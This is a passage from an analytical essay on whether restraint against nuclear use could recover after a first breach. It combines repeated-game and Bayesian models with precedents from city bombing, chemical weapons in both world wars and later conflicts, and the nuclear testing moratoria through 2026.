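Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) gives the general formula for this minimum, which is the gain from violating alone (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from violating alone and from mutual violation (5 − 1).

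Permanent punishment can therefore sustain restraint but never restore it. After a breach, both states get 1 per round for ever when they could be getting 3. Neither can escape by itself, because a state that held back while the other kept violating would get 0. Accidental violations also trigger the punishment. If there were a 1 percent chance of an accident in each round, restraint would last 100 rounds on average and then end permanently.

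The threat may not be believable either. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that permanent punishment hurts the innocent state as well as the guilty one. The violator could propose that both states overlook the breach and return to restraint, and both would gain by agreeing. But a state that expects this agreement has much less reason to fear the punishment.

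Farrell and Maskin's solution is a penalty that the victim does not want to cancel. After a violation, the violator must hold back for a round while the victim violates, so the violator gets 0 and the victim gets 5. Mutual restraint then resumes. If the violator refuses to hold back, the penalty starts again.

We can tell whether this deters a violation by comparing just two rounds, because the payoffs afterwards are the same either way. Over those two rounds, a state that holds back gets 3 + 3δ, and a violator gets 5 + 0. Restraint is therefore at least as good when δ ≥ 2/3.

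The violator must also be willing to accept the penalty. If it accepts, it gets 0 now and 3 in the next round. If it refuses and violates again, both states violate and it gets 1 now, then faces the penalty and gets 0 in the next round. From the third round on, the two paths are the same. Accepting is therefore at least as good as refusing when 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Accepting the penalty takes much less patience than being deterred by it. A government with a discount factor of 1/2 would violate, accept its penalty, return to restraint and then have the same reason to violate again. So an attacker's acceptance of punishment after a nuclear strike would not show that restraint was back for good.

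A longer penalty narrows the gap. With two rounds at 0, deterrence needs a discount factor of only about 0.46, but acceptance needs about 0.58 because the violator has to wait longer for restraint to resume. The rule as a whole therefore works from about 0.58 upwards, compared with 0.67 for a single penalty round. More elaborate penalties can lower the threshold further. Farrell and Maskin (1989) reported in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* that the economist Eric van Damme had shown that cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation whenever the players are patient enough to sustain it at all. With the payoffs above, that requires a discount factor of about 1/2, so in theory two states can keep deterrence and still leave a way back.

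The way back looks much harder in practice. Taken literally, the forgiving rule requires the attacker to suffer a nuclear strike without replying, which hardly any government would do. A more plausible penalty would be to give up captured territory, pay compensation or live under sanctions for some years. The same calculation applies to such penalties if they hurt the attacker as much. But the victim in the model gains from punishing. In reality, countries that impose sanctions lose trade, and countries that confront a nuclear power risk war, so they might want to cancel the penalty early, the kind of acquiescence that worried Quester.

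Parilina and colleagues study a rule under which both players violate for a limited time after the first breach and then return to cooperation, while a second breach ends cooperation for the rest of the game. They set the penalty so that the violator ends up no better off than if it had cooperated throughout. With the payoffs above, one round of mutual violation isn't enough for anyone who discounts the future at all. The violator gets 5 and then 1, which matches the total of 6 from two rounds of restraint but gives it more in the first round. A state with a discount factor of 0.7 needs two rounds of punishment and one with 0.6 needs three, so the same penalty may deter one state and not another.

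Nuclear rivals are often unequal in more basic ways. A victim without nuclear weapons cannot retaliate with them, so any punishment has to come from its allies or from countries with no part in the war. The two-state game leaves out such countries, so it fits India and Pakistan better than a strike on Pickaxe Mountain.

The game also assumes that there will always be another round. Quester thought in 2005 that one of the three most likely routes to nuclear use was a war between India and Pakistan in which neither side backed down. He thought the worst result would be all-out escalation. After that, there might be no further round in which either state could punish or forgive the other. Fear of such a war is a strong reason not to start one, but it can't restore restraint between two states that have destroyed each other. A violator might also hope to end the game by winning outright, which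 matters more for a race to superintelligence.

Under permanent punishment, restraint collapses, as Sagan expects when a tradition is broken. Under the forgiving rule, restraint can be restored, but only if the attacker is actually penalized, which was also Paul's condition.

The game doesn't represent morality separately, but we can add it by changing the payoffs. If a leader felt enough revulsion at using a nuclear weapon to take 2 or more off the lone violator's payoff of 5, violating would no longer beat mutual restraint. He would then hold back without any threat of punishment, as long as the other side also held back. A breach by someone else would not necessarily change this. This is roughly the hopeful version of the taboo account, so much of the argument is about whether the revulsion would survive such a breach.

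### Learning whether nuclear use pays

Governments would also watch whether the attacker got what it wanted. Suppose one government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that nuclear use generally pays. If that idea is true, a nuclear strike has an 80 percent chance of visible success, and if it is false, only a 20 percent chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the government's belief after each outcome:

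after a success: (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 31%

after a failure: (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02/0.74 ≈ 3%

A second success would raise the belief from 31 percent to 64 percent, and a third to 88 percent. This is one explanation of where thresholds come from. A government that would consider a nuclear strike once it was 25 percent sure that such strikes benefit the attacker would need to see one success, and a government that required 50 percent would need to see two. Unlike Granovetter's rioters, these governments respond to what happened to the attacker, not just to the attack itself. A failed strike would make them less willing to use the bomb.

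The starting belief matters a great deal. A government that began at 1 percent would reach only 4 percent after one success and would need four successes to get past 50 percent. If it began at exactly zero, no evidence would move it. Quester's idea of a taboo differs from a starting belief of zero, because people who have never considered an act assign it no probability at all, not even zero. Bayes' rule can't describe the moment when a strike first makes them consider it.

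Before the strike, the government in the example expects success with probability 26 percent and failure with probability 74 percent. Averaged over the two outcomes, its later belief is still 10 percent. Learning alone therefore gives no reason to predict that a first use would, on average, make governments think better of nuclear weapons. Pessimists who predict this have to think either that success is more likely than governments now believe or that governments would reason badly about what they saw.

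Governments might well misjudge what a first nuclear use shows. A leader who breaks an eighty-year record will probably choose a target where the prospects are unusually good, so a success there would be weak evidence about nuclear use elsewhere. Destroying a bunker in a country that can't retaliate, for example, reveals little about attacking the army of a country that can. The attacker would also have good reason to announce a success, while the damage, in lost allies or new nuclear rivals, might take years to appear. If governments allowed for this and treated an apparent success as only one and a half times as likely when nuclear use is worthwhile as when it isn't (0.6 against 0.4), their belief that it is worthwhile would rise from 10 percent to just 14 percent.

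The learning model fits best with Paul's and Quester's emphasis on whether the attacker profits. It does not cover whether nuclear use is right. A government could become 90 percent sure that nuclear strikes work and still refuse to order one, and public revulsion might grow because the strike had worked so well. Leaders also might not be able to weigh the evidence calmly. According to the Stimson Center commentary, abstract reasoning would "go out the window" after a third mushroom cloud, and everyone would scramble, if there were time, to prevent a fourth.

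## Wartime precedents: city bombing and chemical weapons

The bombings of August 1945 are a poor precedent for a future nuclear use, partly because no norm against using nuclear weapons existed yet. The United States also had a monopoly, so no other state could follow its example until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

According to Fitzpatrick, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably sped up the Soviet programme, although Stalin would most likely have wanted a bomb anyway. Britain decided to build its own in 1946, after the US Congress barred the sharing of nuclear technology. In January 1946, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons. But Fitzpatrick thinks arms control grew out of the later arms race rather than Hiroshima, because the victors saw the bombings as the rightful end to a long war. He distrusts the analogy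 between 1945 and a future nuclear use, though he says the history, taken at face value, might suggest that governments respond to nuclear use by relying more on nuclear weapons.

Hiroshima violated an older restraint against bombing civilians in cities, but that restraint had already largely broken down. In 1939, the American president had publicly asked the warring powers not to bomb cities. By the time of Hiroshima, according to Fitzpatrick, American firebombing had burned 67 Japanese cities and killed 300,000 to 500,000 civilians, more than the two atomic bombs had killed by the end of 1945.

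### Why compare nuclear weapons with city bombing

Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?*, use the collapse of this restraint to judge how nuclear non-use would fare after a breach. Their predictions depend on whether the norm rests mainly on moral or strategic logic.

If the taboo rests on moral logic, the effect of a breach should depend on how wrong the breach looks. These predictions draw partly on Tannenwald's and Quester's conjectures about how the taboo might unravel. Quester suggests, for example, that a strike with little collateral damage could lead people to see nuclear weapons as potentially "ordinary". By the same reasoning, burning a city for a minor gain should cause revulsion and strengthen the taboo.

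If the norm rests on strategic logic, governments should care more about what the attacker gained and lost. They might then be more willing to imitate a strike that won a war, however horrifying it was, and less willing to imitate one that achieved nothing, even if it was "clean". The predictions of the two logics therefore differ most for a strike that is both horrifying and successful.

*To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker, 2023), a thesis on the history of the bombing norm, lists the four things that Gibbons and Lieber examine: collateral damage, strategic consequences, who the violators were, and how other countries responded. It also quotes their definition of strategic bombing, which covers air attacks on civilian and industrial infrastructure meant mainly to hurt civilians so badly that morale fails and their government ends the war. The definition excludes an attack on an army camp that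 happens to kill villagers.

City bombing is a reasonable comparison with nuclear use. It violates the principle that armies should spare civilians, and Gibbons and Lieber note that the nuclear taboo also draws on this principle. Like nuclear weapons, bombers seemed to offer a quick victory, and governments held back from bombing cities partly because they feared that the enemy would do the same to them.

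### From Roosevelt's appeal to the burning of Tokyo

Governments began to restrict aerial bombing before they had aeroplanes. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague agreed a five-year ban on dropping weapons from the air, which only Britain refused. A second conference in 1907 prohibited attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means".

Practice was different from the start. *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* (Evangelista 2016) describes how air raids in the First World War, though limited, aimed to terrify civilians, and how Britain afterwards bombed villages in Kurdistan to control its empire. Talks on banning aerial bombing failed in the early 1930s, and one obstacle was that Britain wanted to keep bombing for colonial "policing". German and Italian aircraft destroyed the Spanish town of Guernica in April 1937. Japan was also bombing Chinese cities that year, and the United States and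 other governments protested.

On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the governments at war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. German aircraft were already bombing Polish towns that day, and they bombed Warsaw heavily later that month. The promise lasted longer between Germany and Britain. For about eight months, British bombers mainly attacked warships and dropped leaflets over Germany.

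On 14 May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed more than 800 people. The next day the British cabinet authorised raids on industry in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August, German crews dropped bombs on central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night. In September Germany began the Blitz, a bombing campaign against British cities that killed more than 40,000 civilians.

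Britain at first told its crews to aim at factories and railways. But heavy losses had pushed them into flying at night, when they could seldom find such targets. In August 1941 an official study of their photographs found that only one in three crews that claimed to have hit their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on attacking the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed more than 30,000 people.

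American commanders in Europe preferred to attack particular factories by day, but as the war went on they bombed city centres too. Those in charge of bombing Japan eventually gave up precision bombing almost entirely. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers started fires in Tokyo that killed about 100,000 people.

Gibbons and Lieber conclude that nuclear non-use is "much more fragile than most analysts understand". The rapid collapse of restraint in city bombing supports them. Britain accepted Roosevelt's appeal against bombing civilians, and less than two and a half years later it was targeting civilian morale.

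The early raids also cast doubt on Tannenwald's hope that nuclear use by a "rogue" state would deepen revulsion. Germany and Japan were the rogue states of their day, and their raids caused revulsion in Britain and the United States, but both countries went on to bomb cities on a much larger scale. They seem to have concluded that such enemies deserved it, so revulsion at the attacker did not protect the norm against bombing cities.

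The other hopeful argument is that a breach would discourage imitation if it failed. The Blitz failed, because British morale held and Britain stayed in the war. But British supporters of city bombing could argue that Germany had not dropped enough bombs. A government that badly wants to use a weapon can explain away evidence that it doesn't work, and the same might happen after an unsuccessful nuclear strike.

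### How far the comparison holds

Most of the copying of city bombing took place within the Second World War. Britain bombed German cities while it was fighting for survival against a country that was bombing British ones. This is strong evidence about escalation between enemies, but much weaker evidence about whether a strike in one war would lead other states to do the same in their own wars. Still, the practice continued after 1945, when American bombers burned North Korean cities a few years later in a war that did not threaten the survival of the United States.

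The bombing norm was also much weaker than nuclear non-use is now. The ban of 1899 lapsed after five years, and no government ratified the air warfare rules that jurists drafted in 1923. Respectable people openly argued that bombing cities was right, including the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet. He thought it would end wars quickly and, according to Evangelista, preferred the sudden death of civilians to years of slaughter among young soldiers in the trenches. Governments had never kept to the norm for long, so in 1939 they were abandoning a promise rather than a settled habit. Nuclear non-use has lasted more than eighty years, which is a good reason to expect it to be more durable, though nobody knows how much more.

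Accidents did not cause the wider collapse of restraint, though one probably brought the bombing of capitals forward. In May 1940 German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake, and the Nazi government blamed the Allies. The stray bombs on London mattered more, because they led directly to the raid on Berlin. However, the British cabinet had approved attacks on the Ruhr three months before that raid.

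Accidents could do so much damage because the rule was vague. Towns contained factories, railway stations and barracks, and bombs aimed at any of these killed people living nearby. Each government could claim that it was still attacking military targets and that the enemy had gone beyond them first. There is unlikely to be similar confusion about whether someone has used a nuclear weapon.

So the bombing of cities is a poor analogy for the current nuclear norm, but a better one for a nuclear norm that allowed exceptions, such as strikes on deep bunkers. Governments could then dispute the norm's limits, as they disputed the limits of the bombing norm in 1940.

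Restraint in bombing returned slowly and only partly after the war. According to Evangelista, the US military had listed a hundred urban areas as suitable for atomic attack by mid-1947, when the country had barely a dozen atomic bombs. US forces deliberately attacked villages in Korea and Vietnam, and Soviet forces did the same in Afghanistan. In 1977, 32 years after the firebombing of Tokyo, an international treaty explicitly banned attacks on civilians and the bombing of whole urban areas. Evangelista finds fewer deliberate attacks on civilians in the air wars against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, but says that Syria and Russia have since bombed civilians in Syria as punishment.

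Morality contributed to the improvement, but so did better guidance, which allowed air forces to destroy a bridge without destroying the town around it and so made restraint much easier. The political scientist Ward Thomas, whose history of the norm Gibbons and Lieber use heavily, nevertheless treats its recovery as real. Baker also rejects the idea that the norm died in the world wars. She finds that enforcement best explains its rise and fall, but that the leading power has often weakened the norm and other enforcers have mattered more. If this is also true of nuclear weapons, American leadership may be a weak basis for restoring restraint, even if the United States was not the attacker.

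### Gas in two world wars

Chemical weapons are a useful check on the bombing case. The same governments that burned cities in the Second World War did not use gas against each other's armies, although they had used it freely a generation earlier.

In 1899 the major European powers promised not to fire projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. Germany could argue that cylinders were not projectiles. Britain condemned the attack but released chlorine too, at Loos five months later. France soon followed, and by the end of the war most of the major armies had used gas. It killed about 90,000 soldiers by the usual estimate. Here too, governments copied a weapon even though its first user had gained only some ground with it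 and had not won the battle.

The gas warfare of the First World War ended when the war did, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 then prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war. It did not prohibit owning them, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used gas first, so in effect they had agreed on no first use.

Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Its aircraft dropped mustard gas on soldiers and civilians who had no gas masks and could not retaliate. The Italian government claimed to be responding to Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations imposed economic sanctions because Italy had invaded, not specifically because of the gas. The sanctions excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Japan used gas in China from 1937, also against an enemy that could hardly retaliate, but it had its own reasons and may not have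 been copying Italy.

In 1939, governments expected gas to be among the first weapons used in Europe, and Britain issued gas masks to its whole population. But neither side used gas on any scale on the European battlefield, although Germany secretly had nerve agents that Allied masks did not fully protect against. The restraint did not extend to the death camps, where Germany murdered millions of people with gas.

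Neither moral revulsion nor fear of retaliation fully explains why Britain didn't use gas on German cities. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military advisers to study whether Britain should drench the cities with poison gas, and told them to put morality aside. They advised against it because it probably wouldn't be decisive and Germany would retaliate. But fear of retaliation had not stopped the bombing of cities with ordinary bombs.

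Part of the difference may be that "no gas" was a much clearer limit than "no bombing of civilians". A raid that killed civilians could be explained as an inaccurate attack on a railway, but even one gas attack would clearly break the limit. The organisational cultures of the armed forces may also have mattered. *Which norms matter?* (Legro, 1997) finds that these cultures are a better predictor than the strength of the norms of which restraints survived the Second World War. The Royal Air Force had built its identity around strategic bombing and wanted to prove that it could win a war. No army had a similar attachment to gas, which was awkward to use and slowed its own troops down.

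The limit on using nuclear weapons is at least as clear as the limit on using gas. But nuclear states maintain large organisations whose purpose is to be ready to fire these weapons, and those organisations look more like Bomber Command than like a reluctant chemical corps. It is uncertain whether being ready to use the weapons leads the organisations to want to use them, and decades of non-use suggest that it need not.

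An accident in Italy also turned out differently from the one over London. In December 1943 a German air raid on the port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas escaped and killed dozens of people. The Allies had brought it only for use in retaliation. They did not treat the disaster as the start of a gas war, because they knew where the gas had come from and did not want such a war. An accidental nuclear explosion might be containable under similar conditions, but if a warhead landed in another country, leaders would have much less time to establish what had happened.

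### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983 to 1988, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them in Halabja. UN experts confirmed chemical attacks as early as 1984. Several powerful countries wanted Iraq to avoid defeat, and Iraq faced almost no consequences for the gas attacks while the war lasted. Inspectors later dismantled its chemical arsenal, but only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost.

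Fitzpatrick points out that Iraq's attacks did not lead to a proliferation of chemical weapons programmes or make the weapons legitimate. That is broadly right, although Iran later admitted that it had begun a programme during the war. The main lasting response was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and bans possession as well as use. Legal restraints were therefore stronger five years after Halabja than before Iraq's attacks, even though Iraq had largely escaped punishment. This fits poorly with Paul's and Quester's emphasis on whether the attacker profits.

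The 1993 convention also closed an older loophole. The United States had used large amounts of CS, a kind of tear gas, in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Governments can evidently narrow an exception after a country has used it, though in this case it took about a quarter of a century.

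Syria severely strained the new treaty. In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line", and he now threatened air strikes. Instead, the United States and Russia made a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was a major loss for Syria, but its forces went on to drop chlorine and used sarin again in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response, and it struck again with Britain and France in 2018. The extremist group Islamic State also used mustard gas in the region.

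Other governments did not come to accept these attacks, as Sauer stresses, and even Syria denied them. But Assad could do without their approval because Russia protected him from punishment by blocking international investigations at the Security Council. The norm survived as a shared judgement, but chemical attacks continued to kill people in Syria.

Full restoration in Syria had to wait for a change of government, which came when Assad fell in December 2024. Nearly two years later, and thirteen years after Ghouta, Britain welcomed the destruction of 42 leftover munitions in August 2026 and the return of Syria's rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. In the same statement, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, it added that inspectors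 still had to destroy the rest of the old programme and identify those responsible for past attacks.

The war in Ukraine has brought less lethal but more frequent violations. According to Defence Blog's *OPCW confirms use of banned gas in Ukraine*, two laboratories chosen by the OPCW found CS in a grenade shell and soil from a Ukrainian trench near the village of Illinka, after an attack reported in September 2024. The OPCW had issued two more reports by June 2025. In TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances*, Moscow objects that the OPCW exceeded its mandate and ignored Russian evidence against Ukraine.

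In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka attack. According to stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein*, this was the first inquiry to link the gas to the Russian military, and investigators found a video on Telegram of the drone attack. Ukraine claims about 14,000 similar cases since 2022, some 3,000 of which required medical treatment. Those figures come from one side in the war, but the laboratory results are independent. Britain said in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that OPCW staff had confirmed that Ukraine's method met their standards. The OPCW has not yet said who was responsible.

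The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that Western intelligence agencies think Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them. Thirty-four countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop in the same week that Ukraine circulated its findings. Russia has denied using illegal munitions.

So far Russia has faced only small penalties for this in particular, compared with the wider sanctions over the invasion. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* reports that Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, though 46 governments still voted for it, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports that the European Union's sanctions list for chemical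 weapons covered 25 people and six companies in late 2025.

Britain blames unanswered violations for a rise in allegations of chemical attacks elsewhere, citing Sudan. Imitation is possible, but armed forces in a civil war have their own reasons to use such weapons, and no public evidence shows that forces in Sudan were following Russia's example.

### What follows from choosing these cases

| Breach | Who copied it | What the violator paid | When restraint returned |
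|---|---|---|---|
| German gas at Ypres, 1915 | Britain within five months, then most major armies | Gas attacks on its own troops | When the war ended in 1918; a ban on use in 1925 |
| German city bombing, from 1939 | Britain, then the United States | The destruction of its own cities | A full legal ban in 1977; practice is still uneven |
| Italian gas in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No clear imitator, though Japan used gas in China | Weak sanctions over the invasion, soon lifted | European armies held back from 1939 to 1945 |
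| Iraqi gas, 1983–88 | Iran began a programme | Almost nothing during the war | A stronger treaty in 1993 |
| Syrian gas, from 2013 | Islamic State, in the same region | Most of its arsenal, missile strikes and suspended OPCW rights | After the government fell in 2024 |
| Tear gas in Ukraine, attributed to Russia, from 2022 | No confirmed imitator | Lost votes and limited sanctions | Not yet |

The two rapid collapses began in wars between great powers that could retaliate in kind. Where the victim could not retaliate, the attacker often continued for years, but the practice spread much less to other countries. This suggests that the greatest danger of a nuclear cascade would be among the countries already fighting, while a nuclear strike on a weak state might be followed by more strikes from the same attacker. But six cases are too few to establish this pattern, and they are not independent.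 Memories of Ypres influenced the Geneva Protocol and the caution of 1939, and Iraq's attacks gave new urgency to the treaty that Syria later violated.

Studying only norms that were broken also biases the evidence. Governments are more likely to break weak norms than strong ones, so these cases make restraint look easier to destroy than it is. The norm against nuclear use may have lasted since 1945 because it is unusually strong. But the record could also miss many cases in which one state copied another's breach, since a state that uses gas on a remote village and denies it may leave historians hardly any evidence.

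The choice of a single comparison matters even more. Someone who compares nuclear weapons with city bombing will expect restraint to collapse, as Gibbons and Lieber do. Someone who starts from the use of gas in Ethiopia might predict that a norm can survive an unpunished breach, and then hold in the Second World War. Together, the two cases show that restraint sometimes survives a breach and sometimes doesn't. We can't infer from them how likely either outcome is for a weapon that could kill more people in an hour than gas killed in all of the First World War.

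## Peacetime precedents: nuclear testing and human germline editing

Britain was already at war with Germany when it copied the use of gas and the bombing of cities. In peacetime, a government that sees another break a restraint has more time to decide what to do, and the breach may not have killed anyone. The restraints on nuclear testing and human germline editing are peacetime examples. Germline editing means changing an embryo's genes so that the child will pass the change on to its descendants. Both restraints apply to developing or demonstrating a technology, as a norm against racing to superintelligence would.

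### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By the mid-1950s, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests was alarming people around the world. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would unilaterally stop testing. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, this put the US government under great political pressure. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to sponsor a conference of scientists on how to detect secret tests. Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did not test either.

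The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer but that he would keep to it for the time being. The moratorium survived a breach in its first week because the United States chose to overlook it.

The moratorium had no signed text, no inspectors and no penalties. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union would not resume unless the West did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

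Talks on a permanent ban stalled over inspections. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three on-site inspections and the United States twenty. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared spying because inspectors might discover how much it had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver. Project Syndicate's *nuclear lessons unlearned* reports that weapons establishments were pushing hard to resume testing, and American officials worried that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret.

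In July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test again that autumn, and he brushed aside an objection from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The public learned of the decision on 30 August, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan then proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, and on 5 September, after three Soviet tests, Kennedy ordered American testing to resume underground.

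In *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, Kennedy (1961) promised that the American tests would cause no fallout and kept his offer of a ban on atmospheric tests open until 9 September. Khrushchev rejected it that day. According to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, he said his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany. The United States exploded a small bomb under the Nevada desert on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test.

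The usual count of tests shows how completely restraint collapsed:

| | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 0 | 0 | 59 | 79 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 10 | 96 |

These 244 explosions nearly equalled the two countries' total for all the years before the moratorium. On 27 October 1961, the UN General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to explode a 50-megaton bomb. The Soviet Union exploded it three days later, and no country has ever exploded a more powerful one. In April 1962, the United States also resumed atmospheric testing.

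### How the cascade ended in a treaty

The events of 1961 and 1962 fit the definition of a cascade, though a small one. One state's breach led its main rival to follow, and within a year testing was routine again for both. Britain also carried out two tests in Nevada. But France was already testing, and China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964, had begun its programme in the 1950s.

The United States might have resumed testing even if the Soviet Union had not. Congress and the military were pressing Kennedy to do so. But he had promised to try every diplomatic route before resuming underground tests, and a panel of scientists had told him that summer that there was no urgent technical need for them. Kennedy's *White House Statement on Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Weapons Tests* treats the Soviet decision as ending the moratorium and leaving the United States to consider its own national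 interests. The breach seems at least to have determined when the United States resumed, and it let the country do so without political damage.

Less than two years later, on 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Neither superpower has tested in any of those places since, so that part of the restraint returned in a more durable form. The moratorium had also covered underground tests, but the treaty allowed them, and restraint on those did not return for decades. Both superpowers carried out most of their tests after signing the treaty.

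One explanation for this split is that people objected to fallout rather than to testing as such. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* argues that the resumed tests increased public fear of fallout until it forced governments to negotiate. If so, the breach helped bring about the treaty, much as Tannenwald hopes that revulsion at a nuclear strike could strengthen the taboo. Another explanation is that each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, so a ban on them avoided the quarrel over inspections. Both explanations fit the treaty that the governments signed, and it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

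Many historians partly credit the treaty to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which came after the breach. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war, and afterwards both wanted an agreement that would lower the tension. Khrushchev raised a test ban again in his letters to Kennedy that winter.

However, the West had already offered a ban on atmospheric tests before the Cuban missile crisis, in September 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused both times. The United States and the Soviet Union also went on testing in the atmosphere during the crisis. By 1963 both had completed large series of tests and had less to lose by stopping, and Khrushchev had quarrelled openly with China. The crisis probably made him readier to accept an offer he already had. This is only partly encouraging for anyone who hopes that restraint would return after a nuclear use, because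 the fright that helped in 1963 came from the missile crisis and not from the breach of the testing moratorium.

### Later tests and who copied them

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992. China ended the pause in testing in October 1993. President Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but never carried one out. France broke its own moratorium in September 1995 and exploded six bombs by the following January, amid boycotts of French goods and protests across the Pacific. The United States, Russia and Britain still did not test, and in 1996 all five countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans every nuclear explosion.

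The Chinese and French tests are the best evidence that a moratorium can survive open breaches by major powers. Unlike the Soviet Union when it broke the moratorium in 1961, China and France both said they would stop once a treaty was ready, so other governments could treat the tests as a last series rather than the start of a race.

India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May 1998. Quester finds it reassuring that no rush of new nuclear states followed, but he counts the Indian and Pakistani tests together. If India's tests alone are the breach, Pakistan copied it within 17 days. It did so even though the United States had already imposed sanctions on India and was offering Pakistan aid and support if it held back. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, was under intense pressure at home to show that Pakistan could match India, and he announced six explosions by the end of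 the month.

The UN Security Council condemned India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests, and several governments cut off aid. The United States relaxed its sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The punishment was therefore fairly light, yet neither country has tested again, and no third country took their example as permission.

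North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions, which eventually covered most of the country's exports but did not stop the tests. Few other states were in a position to follow North Korea's example, so the sanctions should not be credited with the fact that none did. South Korea and Japan had no bomb to test and relied on American protection. The established nuclear powers had nothing to learn from a country whose weapons were decades behind theirs.

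### Testing since President Trump's order

In late October 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that some people thought Trump was referring only to missiles. The energy secretary said a few days later that the plans did not include nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

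A year later, the United States had still not exploded a nuclear weapon. On 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, which NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American warheads, described as an experiment in detecting low-yield nuclear tests. The last confirmed nuclear test by any country was North Korea's in 2017.

The argument has instead been about secret tests. Early in 2026, the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its old test site, Lop Nur, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the seismic data are inconclusive. China called the accusation baseless and a pretext for American tests, according to Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*. But Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, considers the suspicion enough to justify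 preparing to resume explosive testing, as Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports.

Suspicion can therefore do some of the damage of an open breach. The rule against nuclear explosions is clear in principle, but nobody can be certain from a distance whether a country has broken it with a very low-yield test. On-site inspections under the CTBT could settle many such disputes, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more states to ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

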